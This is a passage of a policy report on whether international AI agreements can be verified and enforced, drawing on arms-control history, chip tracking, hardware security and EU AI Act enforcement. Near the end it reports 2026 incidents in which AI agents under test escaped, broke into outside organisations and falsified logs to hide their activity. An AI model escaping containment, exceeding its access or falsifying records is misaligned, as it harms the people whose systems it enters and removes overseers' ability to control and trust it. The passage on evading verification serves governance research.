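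A neutral agency with access to flight-test data might have helped other governments judge the INF dispute, but it would not have removed both powers' concern about China, whose missiles the treaty did not limit. Scharre and Lamberth trace the collapse of several Cold War agreements to the same cause. Limits that suit two rivals become less attractive to them when a third country builds the same weapons freely.

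New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits.

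Just after the New START treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported informal understanding that neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months. Russia says it offered to keep the warhead limit for another year if the United States did too, but received no reply, according to Tuổi Trẻ's *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*, a Vietnamese report from October 2026. The American government wants any new treaty to include China. Russia wants one to take account of British and French weapons, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. France has announced that it will enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

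In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Their statement does not limit any weapons. The United States and Russia can now both add warheads to their existing missiles, and neither can send inspectors to check whether the other is doing so.

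### Nuclear tests under a treaty that never came into force

The Soviet Union stopped nuclear test explosions in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban them permanently, but it takes effect only if 44 named countries ratify it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists nine that have not, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, fewer than twelve of the more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945 took place in the past three decades.

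Each government enforces the moratorium on its own laboratories. The international organisation preparing for the treaty runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect shock waves, sound and radioactive particles, and it picked up all six North Korean tests. No other case here comes as close to having an inspecting agency. But the organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty comes into force, and very small explosions are hard to detect from a distance. When President Trump in late 2025 accused Russia and China of testing secretly, both denied it, and no international inspector could visit their test sites to check.

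Stopping nuclear testing was easier for countries that had already learned a great deal from it. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and could maintain its weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. China had carried out only about 45, so it arguably gave up more. Each country's restraint also depends on what the others do. In October 2025, Trump ordered preparations for testing. In Sputnik's *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026), the Russian foreign ministry says that Russia still observes its moratorium but would have to respond to an American test.

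### Blinding lasers, and the mine bans that major powers avoided

By the early 1990s, lasers were becoming powerful enough to blind soldiers permanently. A Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale, and the US Army was developing a laser that could damage eyes as well as enemy optical equipment. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely. No agency inspects for them. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the ban's success partly to its narrow scope. Armies may still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily and serve much the same purpose on the battlefield.

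The bans on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 were meant to make armies give up weapons they used. Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets, many of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. Campaign groups and mostly smaller states led the negotiations, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Even so, the landmine ban had 164 members by 2022, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. The United States even promised in 2014 to stop using such mines outside the Korean peninsula, but it supplied Ukraine with both kinds of weapon after Russia's full-scale invasion.

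Scharre and Lamberth warned in 2022 that countries near Russia might reconsider the landmine ban. Five countries that border Russia have since left the landmine treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster-munitions treaty in March 2025. These countries left lawfully after giving notice, so neither national police nor a global agency would have had a violation to act on. Most other members stayed, though few of them face a comparable threat.

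### What successful limits have in common

Scharre and Lamberth listed 44 attempts to control weapons, beginning with ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows. They classed six as failures, three as short-lived and three as agreements that collapsed once more than two powers mattered. They left three ancient rules unrated. The remaining 29 had at least some success, but several covered places where nobody had yet put the banned weapons, such as the moon and the seabed. They also counted the limits on long-range nuclear weapons as a success, four years before New START expired.

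In their view, states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it seems, and military value matters most. A limit has a better chance if it is clear and states can obey it, if few states need to agree, and if each can see what the others are doing. Whether the agreement is legally binding makes little difference, and fear that an enemy will respond in kind does much more to keep states to it.

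The rules on submarine warfare failed in both world wars because crews could not obey them without losing the use of their weapon. The laws of naval war required a submarine to warn a merchant ship and protect its crew before sinking it. To do this, the submarine had to surface, where even a merchant ship could ram or shell it. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to do so. Germany largely followed the rules at the start of both wars, then abandoned them each time. The United States had protested against German submarine attacks in the First World War, but it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Better inspection would not have helped, since nobody disputed what the submarines were doing.

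It is also hard to predict how a new technology will develop. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and in 1915 Germany released gas from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth therefore advise that early bans should describe a weapon's intended purpose rather than its technical details. For AI, following this advice would make verification harder, because chips are easier to check than intentions.

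Their explanation may partly reflect hindsight, because historians who know that armies gave up a weapon may rate it as less valuable for that reason. Evidence from the time is more reliable, such as the Joint Chiefs' objections in 1969 or naval spending in 1921.

### Does history forget restraint?

Maas (2022) argues in *Paths Untaken* that technological restraint is more common than it looks, because people remember the weapons governments built and the treaties that failed but forget abandoned designs. For example, the physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up work on "death dust", a radioactive powder for poisoning territory. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas has collected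 about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, though many still need investigation.

Some of these technologies were poor investments. American engineers spent years on a nuclear-powered bomber, but protecting the crew from radiation took heavy shielding, and long-range missiles could do the same job. Maas says that electric cars declined in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also a serious handicap. He accepts that motives are hard to separate, and he warns against assuming that any abandoned technology must have been useless, because in a few cases the decision seems to have reflected real concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure.

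Both points can be right, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the major powers seriously consider 100 weapons. They build 60 useful ones, drop 35 that would not have worked well, and drop 5 that would have been very useful. If historians remember every weapon that was built but only a tenth of the others, the powers will seem to have shown restraint in 4 of 64 cases, or about 6 per cent, when they actually did so in 40 per cent. But they still gave up only 5 of the 65 useful weapons, or about 8 per cent. Restraint can therefore be much more common than people think because so many cases are forgotten, but this does not show that powers often give up what they badly want.

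The research group AI Impacts has looked for cases of that more demanding kind. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines them as cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and held back because of harm that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes three:

- Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost only about a thousandth as much. Scientists and campaigners have blocked most experiments.
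- Many countries have banned nuclear power or regulated it so heavily that few companies build plants. In the United States, safety rules have raised construction costs about tenfold.
- Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought Covid-19 vaccines into use more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. Researchers held no such trial until several vaccines already had approval.

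AI Impacts credits strong social norms for the restraint, backed by regulators who are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful. Most of these regulators were national, which is encouraging for national enforcement. But AI Impacts' main reason for doubt is that it's unclear who was really tempted. The benefits of a cooler climate or a faster vaccine would have been spread across whole populations, so no company or government could have captured most of them. None of the three cases involved a rival that would have gained a military advantage by going ahead. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes weapons only in a list of plausible cases that AI Impacts has not investigated.

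### Do powers give up only what they do not need?

The powers in the table gave up weapons they wanted. Britain and the United States wanted battleships, and Soviet leaders wanted the missiles they had just deployed. Each accepted a limit because its rival gave up weapons too and because it had other ways to defend itself. The INF Treaty left both sides with long-range missiles, and the United States replaced biological weapons with nuclear weapons in its plans for deterrence. A power will therefore sometimes give up a weapon it wants if it expects to be about as safe without it.

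*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds that major powers have not clearly restricted any powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The Baruch Plan would have required the United States to give up one such technology, nuclear weapons, but the plan failed. Major powers have also tended to leave agreements once they felt they needed a restricted weapon, as Japan did with battleships and the United States did with missile defences.

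The record gives little support to the idea that restraint requires a global agency. Rivals checked each other's ships and missiles for years without one, and later negotiated inspections that gave each of them direct evidence. There is also little evidence that an agency would have saved these arms agreements, since most ended because a government openly withdrew or because nobody agreed on a replacement.

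### How strongly powers want frontier AI

American and Chinese demand for frontier AI is high by the standard used for weapons. AI Impacts estimated annual funding for AI at roughly $100 billion around 2023, equal to a twentieth of the world's military spending, and companies have since spent far more. Both countries already have the technology, and they have not agreed to limit it, so there is no limit to verify or enforce between them. On these measures, frontier AI belongs with battleships and nuclear missiles rather than with blinding lasers.

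AI is also commercially valuable in a way that those weapons were not, since each new model can bring in customers who help to pay for the next. Maas finds that restraint has been easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He considers these conditions absent or weaker for AI.

The halt proposed by Scher and colleagues would prohibit even some training runs smaller than those companies have already carried out. They acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that governments do not yet have the political will. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but others did not, the next country might take a couple of years to catch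 up. The rise of other powers took decades to undermine the ABM and INF treaties, but it could threaten an AI agreement almost at once. The United States and China would need to bring other countries in early, which is harder with mutual inspections designed for two rivals.

Demand could fall if leaders came to think the danger of losing control outweighed the benefits of winning, as in Roussel and colleagues' model. Governments might then ban only the most dangerous systems and keep using the rest, as they banned blinding lasers and kept dazzlers. Scher and colleagues would allow existing AI systems to stay in use for this reason. But engineers can design a laser that does not blind people permanently, whereas nobody knows how much training would produce an AI system that people could not control. Until researchers can estimate that amount better, a cautious limit will also prohibit some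 systems that governments want and could have used safely.

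## Technical studies: what can be checked about AI, and by whom

Two rival states can rely on national enforcement alone only if each can tell whether the other is enforcing the rules. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break this problem into four questions:

- Did each declared data centre do the work its owner reported?
- Did that work follow the rules, for example by including a safety test?
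- Did any declared data centre also do work that its owner left out?
- Does anyone have a large collection of undeclared chips?

A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors catch 90 per cent of false reports but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, it will hide a data centre. Satellites and spies can help find undeclared chips, but checking what happens inside a building usually requires the owner's cooperation.

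### What outsiders can see

Satellites can photograph large data centres during construction, and infrared cameras can detect their heat once the chips are running. Smaller data centres are easier to miss, and some training runs need little power. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. But training BLOOM took less than a hundredth of the computing that the example rule allows without a test.

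Electricity use also reveals little about what the chips are doing, because climate simulations and financial models can draw steady power too. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies such work as AI training, so a government that accused a rival on this evidence couldn't tell its allies how likely it was to be wrong.

Chips are easier to follow. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation. Outsiders can watch for new factories, and customs records give some idea of where the chips go. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites.

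Inspectors need access to chips to track them after they are sold. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly moves 10,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who asks to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing, since 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95. If only 1,000 chips are missing, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Sampling is therefore good at detecting large diversions, provided that nobody can fake a chip's identity.

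### How long a forbidden training run takes

The example rule forbids an untested training run above 10^26 operations. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the time a run needs in seconds is

10^26 / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14).

Training takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, with 100,000 chips, and about 289 days with 10,000. After that the government has a finished model, which it can copy. An agreement holds only if the other side responds soon enough, so these times are a rough guide to how fast a check must work. The inspection intervals in this table are invented for illustration.

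| Observation | 100,000 chips (29 days) | 10,000 chips (289 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Show the building before the run starts, but not the run | May miss the building |
| Yearly count of chips | 8% chance of falling during the run | 79% chance of falling during the run |
| Inspectors' visit every 90 days | 32% chance of falling during the run | At least three visits during the run |
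| Sensors that inspectors read monthly | Evidence within a month, when the run may be over | Evidence within a month, with most of the run still to come |
| Whistleblowers and spies | At any time, or never | At any time, or never |

Even a well-timed visit helps only if the inspector can tell what the chips are computing. Governments then need time to agree on what the evidence means. The IAEA's Board took nearly fifteen months to refer its 2025 finding on Iran to the Security Council, longer than either of these runs would last.

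### Six ways to look inside

Baker and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts to find out how a state could check another government's compliance with AI rules if that government were determined to hide a violation. They describe six largely independent "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions. Their working paper covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. They don't say which organisations should do the checking, so the last column here is an inference from how each method works.

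| Layer | Readiness | Secrets at risk | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Early versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them | Few if the features work; models and code if they fail | Anyone who trusts the chip and its maker |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Designs exist; the strongest versions need new hardware | Models, code and users' data | A rival or an agency, using devices both sides have examined |
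| Sensors for power and other physical signals | Early tests; several unsolved problems | Patterns of use, plus models and data when inspectors repeat the work | A rival or an agency, with a jointly guarded computer |
| Whistleblower programmes | Usable at short notice | Whatever staff disclose | An agency or a rival, if the host protects its staff |
| Interviews with staff | Usable at short notice | Whatever staff let slip | An agency or a rival, with the host's consent |
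| National intelligence | In use | Potentially anything | A rival state |

The chip-based layer depends on two features. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved software, and that software could keep a record of the chip's work. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed calculation on their combined secret information without showing that information to each other. For example, a company could supply its model and an inspector a safety test, and both would learn only whether the model passed. The chip would add a digital signature as evidence that it had run the agreed test.

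The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has piloted this kind of evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. Engineers have also published a limited version of certificates that record which code and data produced a model. These early efforts are encouraging, but a test with a willing company is much easier than one with a hostile government that owns the chips.

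Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for that harder job. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a widely used Intel security device despite its high certification. Researchers found 55 weaknesses in related Intel and AMD products in 2024. Hardware flaws can be impossible to repair, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust chips that American companies designed, or the United States would have to trust Chinese ones.

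Separate recording devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can design them for security and add them to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a gateway that would capture a data centre's network traffic so that both sides could check it later. Recording everything that passes between individual chips would require manufacturers to change some of the most advanced parts of the hardware. Inspectors also need readable traffic, so the owner may have to share its encryption keys.

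The third layer combines sensors with repeating some of the work. Inspectors take random segments of a declared training run, repeat them on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results. Sensors then show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing the chips could have done. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), one of the few tests on real hardware, measured the current that an Nvidia H200 drew during training, everyday use of models, work unrelated to AI, and training hidden inside declared use. A large data centre would be a much harder test, with thousands of chips and an owner trying to mislead the sensors.

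Small measurement errors matter when a country has many chips. In a year, 100,000 chips can do about 1.26 × 10^27 operations, so a forbidden run would take up 8 per cent of their capacity. With a million chips, the same run would take up 0.8 per cent. Sensors with a margin of error of 2 per cent would probably expose the run in the first case but could miss it in the second if the government spread the work thinly.

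Rivals could share a trusted computer without a neutral agency. The inspecting side would provide the machines and guard them against tampering, while the host would guard the room and control what information left it. Both would examine the design of every device and take some apart to look for hidden functions. This partly resolves the conflict between transparency and security, because inspectors could learn that a run broke the rules without learning how to build the model. But the methods that best protect secrets also need the most research.

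The layers that rely on people are ready sooner. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. A conspiracy involving even a fraction of that many people would be hard to keep secret. Under a formal programme, staff could see what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly and receive rewards for reporting violations. A government could try to avoid exposure by using a small, closely watched team, and it may need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that people could misuse verification methods. The danger seems greatest with methods that involve questioning and monitoring people.

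Intelligence services are the only layer of verification that needs no permission from the country under suspicion. Baker and colleagues think the services should remain national, because governments would not want an international agency that spied on them. A country without strong services could rely on the rivalry between the United States and China, trusting each to watch the other. That works as long as neither has a reason to exaggerate or keep quiet about what it finds.

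### Which tools are ready

Ansari rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms, using published research and personal judgement rather than a panel of experts. In general, a national regulator could start with tools that exist today, while the tools most useful for a treaty between rivals need years of development. The table below covers the main mechanisms. Its last two columns are again inferences.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Secrets it exposes | Who could run it |
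|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Ready | Customers and the scale of their work | Host state |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near | Customers' identity and purpose | Host state |
| Power monitoring | Ready for rough estimates | Size and timing of activity | Host state; a rival can see only part |
| Physical inspection | Ready | Hardware, building layout and anything else in view | Agency or rival, with permission |
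| Register of advanced chips | Near | How many chips each owner has, and where | Agency, with help from chipmakers and host states |
| Remote checks on a chip's location | Near | Rough location | Any of them, if nobody has tampered with the chip |
| Counters for operations inside a chip | Needs research | Amount of computing, but not its content | Agency or rival, if it trusts the chip |
| Proof of how a developer trained a model | Needs research | Model and training data, to a trusted computer | Agency or rivals jointly |
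| Remote off-switches | Need research | Little, but they give outsiders control | A chip-producing state or a group of governments |
| Joint electronic approval of each run | Speculative | Plans for large runs | Several governments together |

Software that sorts computing work by its power use, network traffic and similar signs is more developed than most methods of checking AI. In tests it recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. But the tests involved cooperative cloud companies, and nobody has systematically tested the software against owners who disguise their work. The result suggests that the software could help a regulator supervise ordinary businesses, but it is much weaker evidence that it would work on a rival's military laboratory.

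Location checks measure how quickly a chip responds to coded messages from several dozen servers at known places. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a response arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and maintaining such a network would cost less than $1 million over several years. The weakness is that if a chip's owner extracts the secret key that identifies it, another device can respond in its place.

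A counter inside each chip would measure training directly. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers built that function to find faults, and a determined owner could interfere with it. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security circuits across a chip. At 40,000 transistors each, they would use about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari expects that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. If work had begun in April 2026, they would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Governments may have less power to insist on them by then, because that power depends on there being so few advanced chipmakers. Ansari thinks this advantage could fade as early as 2032 or last until about 2036.

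No chip can withstand every attack by a state that owns it. Ansari therefore proposes a lower standard, similar to the one for IAEA seals, under which tampering must leave traces that inspectors can find. A state laboratory could open and alter individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be impractically expensive. The more serious risk is that a government changes the design before production, so that every chip is compromised when it leaves the factory.

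Remote off-switches would combine verification with punishment. In one design, a chip needs a regularly renewed licence and slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed when the licence expires. A group of governments that controlled the licences could stop a training run without the host state's help, giving it powers close to those of a supranational body. If one chip-producing country controlled them, it could switch off another country's computers. Ansari considers the political objections harder to overcome than the engineering ones.

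The shortage of ready technology strengthens the case for inspectors in the near future. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often take the place of tools that don't exist yet. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and check that nothing leaves. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes video tours as relatively established. In these tours, an auditor tells data centre staff where to point the camera. A tour can confirm where chips are without a foreigner entering the building, though it can't show what the chips have computed.

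National regulators would still be useful to a foreign inspector. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require the host government to report violations on its territory, since it should usually notice them first. If the government reports a company's violation, other states can reasonably hold the company responsible rather than the government. If inspectors later find an obvious violation that the government never mentioned, they have grounds to suspect that it was involved. States can then judge one another's enforcement, but only if they have an independent source to check the government's reports against.

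### Which IAEA methods would transfer

The IAEA compares what a country's government reports with what inspectors find and what other sources contain. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools the agency uses for this, and works through three of them in detail.

The IAEA's database of public information is its easiest tool to copy for AI. It automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements, social media posts and photographs twice a day. Software labels each item by country and subject, and analysts spend between a few minutes and an hour a day correcting the results. Krawec rates a version for AI as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. It would contain only what people had already made public, so it would expose no new secrets, but a secret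 project might leave few traces in it.

Voluntary reporting is moderately feasible. Some countries tell the IAEA more about their nuclear trade than they have to, and AI companies could publish more about their computing, safety tests and incidents. Many already publish descriptions of their models' abilities and risks. A company would choose which secrets to disclose, and its government could encourage openness by threatening stricter laws. Such reports help a national regulator that can question the company, but they give a rival country little protection against deliberate lies.

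Krawec gives a low rating to compulsory hardware lists, the equivalent of the IAEA's inventories of nuclear material. Owners would report the chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment in each data centre to a central authority, which would keep the lists confidential. The obstacle is that no such authority exists. A national regulator could collect the same lists without new technology, but a rival country would need some way to check them.

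### A complete design: the MIRI draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines most of these methods. It would gather AI chips in places inspectors can monitor. Outside those places, nobody could keep a cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also limits a cluster's memory and counts chips joined by fast connections as one cluster, so owners can't avoid the rule by putting them in separate rooms.

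The limit on unmonitored chips works by making large training runs too slow. These times assume the same 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip:

| What the draft restricts | Threshold in operations | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training that needs approval and monitoring | 10^22 | 18 days |
| Further training of existing models, prohibited above this level | 10^23 | 6 months |
| New training, prohibited above this level | 10^24 | 5 years |

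The 16-chip limit therefore protects the ban on large new models well, but in less than three weeks someone could use unmonitored chips to complete a training run that legally needs approval.

Scher and colleagues defend the search for existing chips against the objection that new ones will soon greatly outnumber them. They argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also reject a purely voluntary declaration, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

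A central technical body would track chips from the factory and coordinate checks on their use. It would also help monitor research and keep a list of approved training methods. Its director could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, the two countries the body would most need to inspect, and each could veto its decisions.

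The council would also approve challenge inspections, and the draft requires consensus for the council's proactive decisions. Either power could therefore apparently block a challenge inspection of its own territory. The chemical weapons treaty is stricter, because stopping an inspection takes a three-quarters vote. The draft partly compensates by keeping inspectors at declared sites and encouraging both powers to collect their own intelligence.

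Inspectors could give other countries little warning of an open breach. A government that expelled them from a monitored data centre with 100,000 chips could pass the 10^24 threshold in about seven hours, although it might need far more training to build a dangerous system. Other members would then have to decide how to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If countries dismantled their chips and factories, a violator might need a decade to rebuild them, but the world would also lose the AI services it already uses. The draft instead keeps the chips running and relies on strong verification and governments' willingness to act.

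### Smaller training runs, copied models and rules on use

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls to a third of its previous level every year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years.

| Chips | Time today | After one year | After three years |
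|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 1 day |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 96 days | 11 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 2.6 years | 107 days |

A sudden discovery could shorten these times further. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, by itself saved about two years of ordinary progress.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose letting regulators quickly lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a given test score with less computing than before. This keeps the rule up to date, but inspectors would have to cover more and smaller data centres each year. Baker and colleagues accept that no verification system can hold back a particular ability forever. They would use verification to study the newest systems and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Scher and colleagues would restrict research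 that makes training more efficient, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Checking what researchers think and write about would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and the researchers' own governments would probably do most of the checking.

Spreading one training run over many sites creates a similar problem. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data that can enter or leave a group of chips, so that the chips can answer users' questions but can't take part in a larger training run. Ansari cites warnings that this limit will become less useful as developers learn to train with less communication. It remains unclear whether training across many sites can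 keep up with the largest data centres.

Copied models are harder to control than new training because running a model takes fewer chips than training one. Scher and Thiergart propose security strong enough to keep a model from leaving a data centre, and close monitoring of the building. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting models so that only monitored chips can run them. Ansari notes that the largest models fill terabytes of storage, which may make theft easier to notice. None of this helps once a developer has published a model for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop training before a dangerous model exists, since controlling its use afterwards would require much more invasive inspection.

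Training limits also don't cover how people use a model. A developer can improve a model's answers by giving it more computing time for each question, or use a large model to teach a smaller one that stays below the threshold. Inspectors could rerun samples of declared work to check which model produced them, much as they would for training. Baker and colleagues think this could work for large-scale use. Ansari found very little research on controlling computing once a model is in use. For now, the host state is best placed to monitor use, through cloud companies' records and its power to demand information from them.

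Rules that require a safety test are also hard to check, because a chip can prove that a test took place but not that it was any good. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of such tests as still in its early stages. A government could open its data centres, answer every question truthfully and show that its model had passed, and still have a model that does something dangerous the test didn't cover.

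## AI rules and diplomacy in practice up to December 2026

Governments have so far enforced AI rules almost entirely against companies. The European Commission can fine a developer, California can sue one, and the US government can stop an American company from exporting chips or serving foreign customers. Agreements between governments are much weaker. The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other of incidents, but neither has announced any inspections.

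| Rules | Who enforces them | Strongest penalty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | European Commission | Large fines, or removal from the EU market | Military systems, and perhaps models still in testing |
| California's frontier AI law | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Developers need no approval to train a model |
| US federal safety reviews | Nobody | None | Companies can decline |
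| US export controls | US government | Criminal prosecution and loss of export rights | Training by American companies at home |
| US–China agreements of 2026 | Nobody | None | No announced verification |

### The European Union as a supranational enforcer

The European Union comes closest to having a supranational body for AI. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and run products such as chatbots. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The Commission doesn't need each member state's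 consent, though a company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

National authorities enforce the EU AI Act's rules within their borders for most AI systems other than general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). One regulator therefore oversees the few developers of general-purpose models, while national officials oversee the far more numerous businesses that use AI.

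The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the example rule. But developers don't have to pass an independent safety test before they start training.

Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission first acted in late August, sending requests for information to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, more than 30 of the companies had not published a proper summary of their training data. Other requests asked developers of some of the world's most advanced models about security,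 outside evaluation and how they monitored use. A company can be fined for giving misleading answers, and the AI Office can test its model if the answers are insufficient.

These requests followed several break-ins by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The American broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. In separate tests, a configuration error connected Anthropic's systems to the internet, and they got into three outside organisations.

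Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and made formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). By mid-October the Commission had not announced any fines.

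The investigation also exposed a gap in the law. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing but argues that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree, so the dispute may go to court. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as such a test.

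For an agreement that limits training, this gap matters more than the size of the fines. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could do little about a company that trained a dangerous model and used it only in its own research. Even a rule that applied at release might come too late. In a November 2026 paper described by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model creates a threat before anyone has committed an offence. He wants developers of models with serious hacking abilities to notify a regulator confidentially, reduce the risks and limit access, but he doesn't propose a licence for every model.

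The AI Office may also have too few experts. Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office can call on a panel of independent scientists, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Employees of AI companies can report violations to it securely, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

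The European Commission can make demands of American companies because they want to sell in Europe. Its authority also rests on common courts and laws that EU members accepted long before frontier AI became a concern. A global agency would start with neither advantage.

### Binding state laws and voluntary federal rules

In the United States, some state laws on AI are binding, while federal safety reviews are voluntary. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the example rule. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety plan and follow it. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A similar law in New York, which takes effect on 1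 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small amount for a company that spends billions on computing. The law does not require an independent test before training, so a company could obey it and still break the example rule. But officials can enforce a developer's published safety plan, because ignoring the plan breaks the law.

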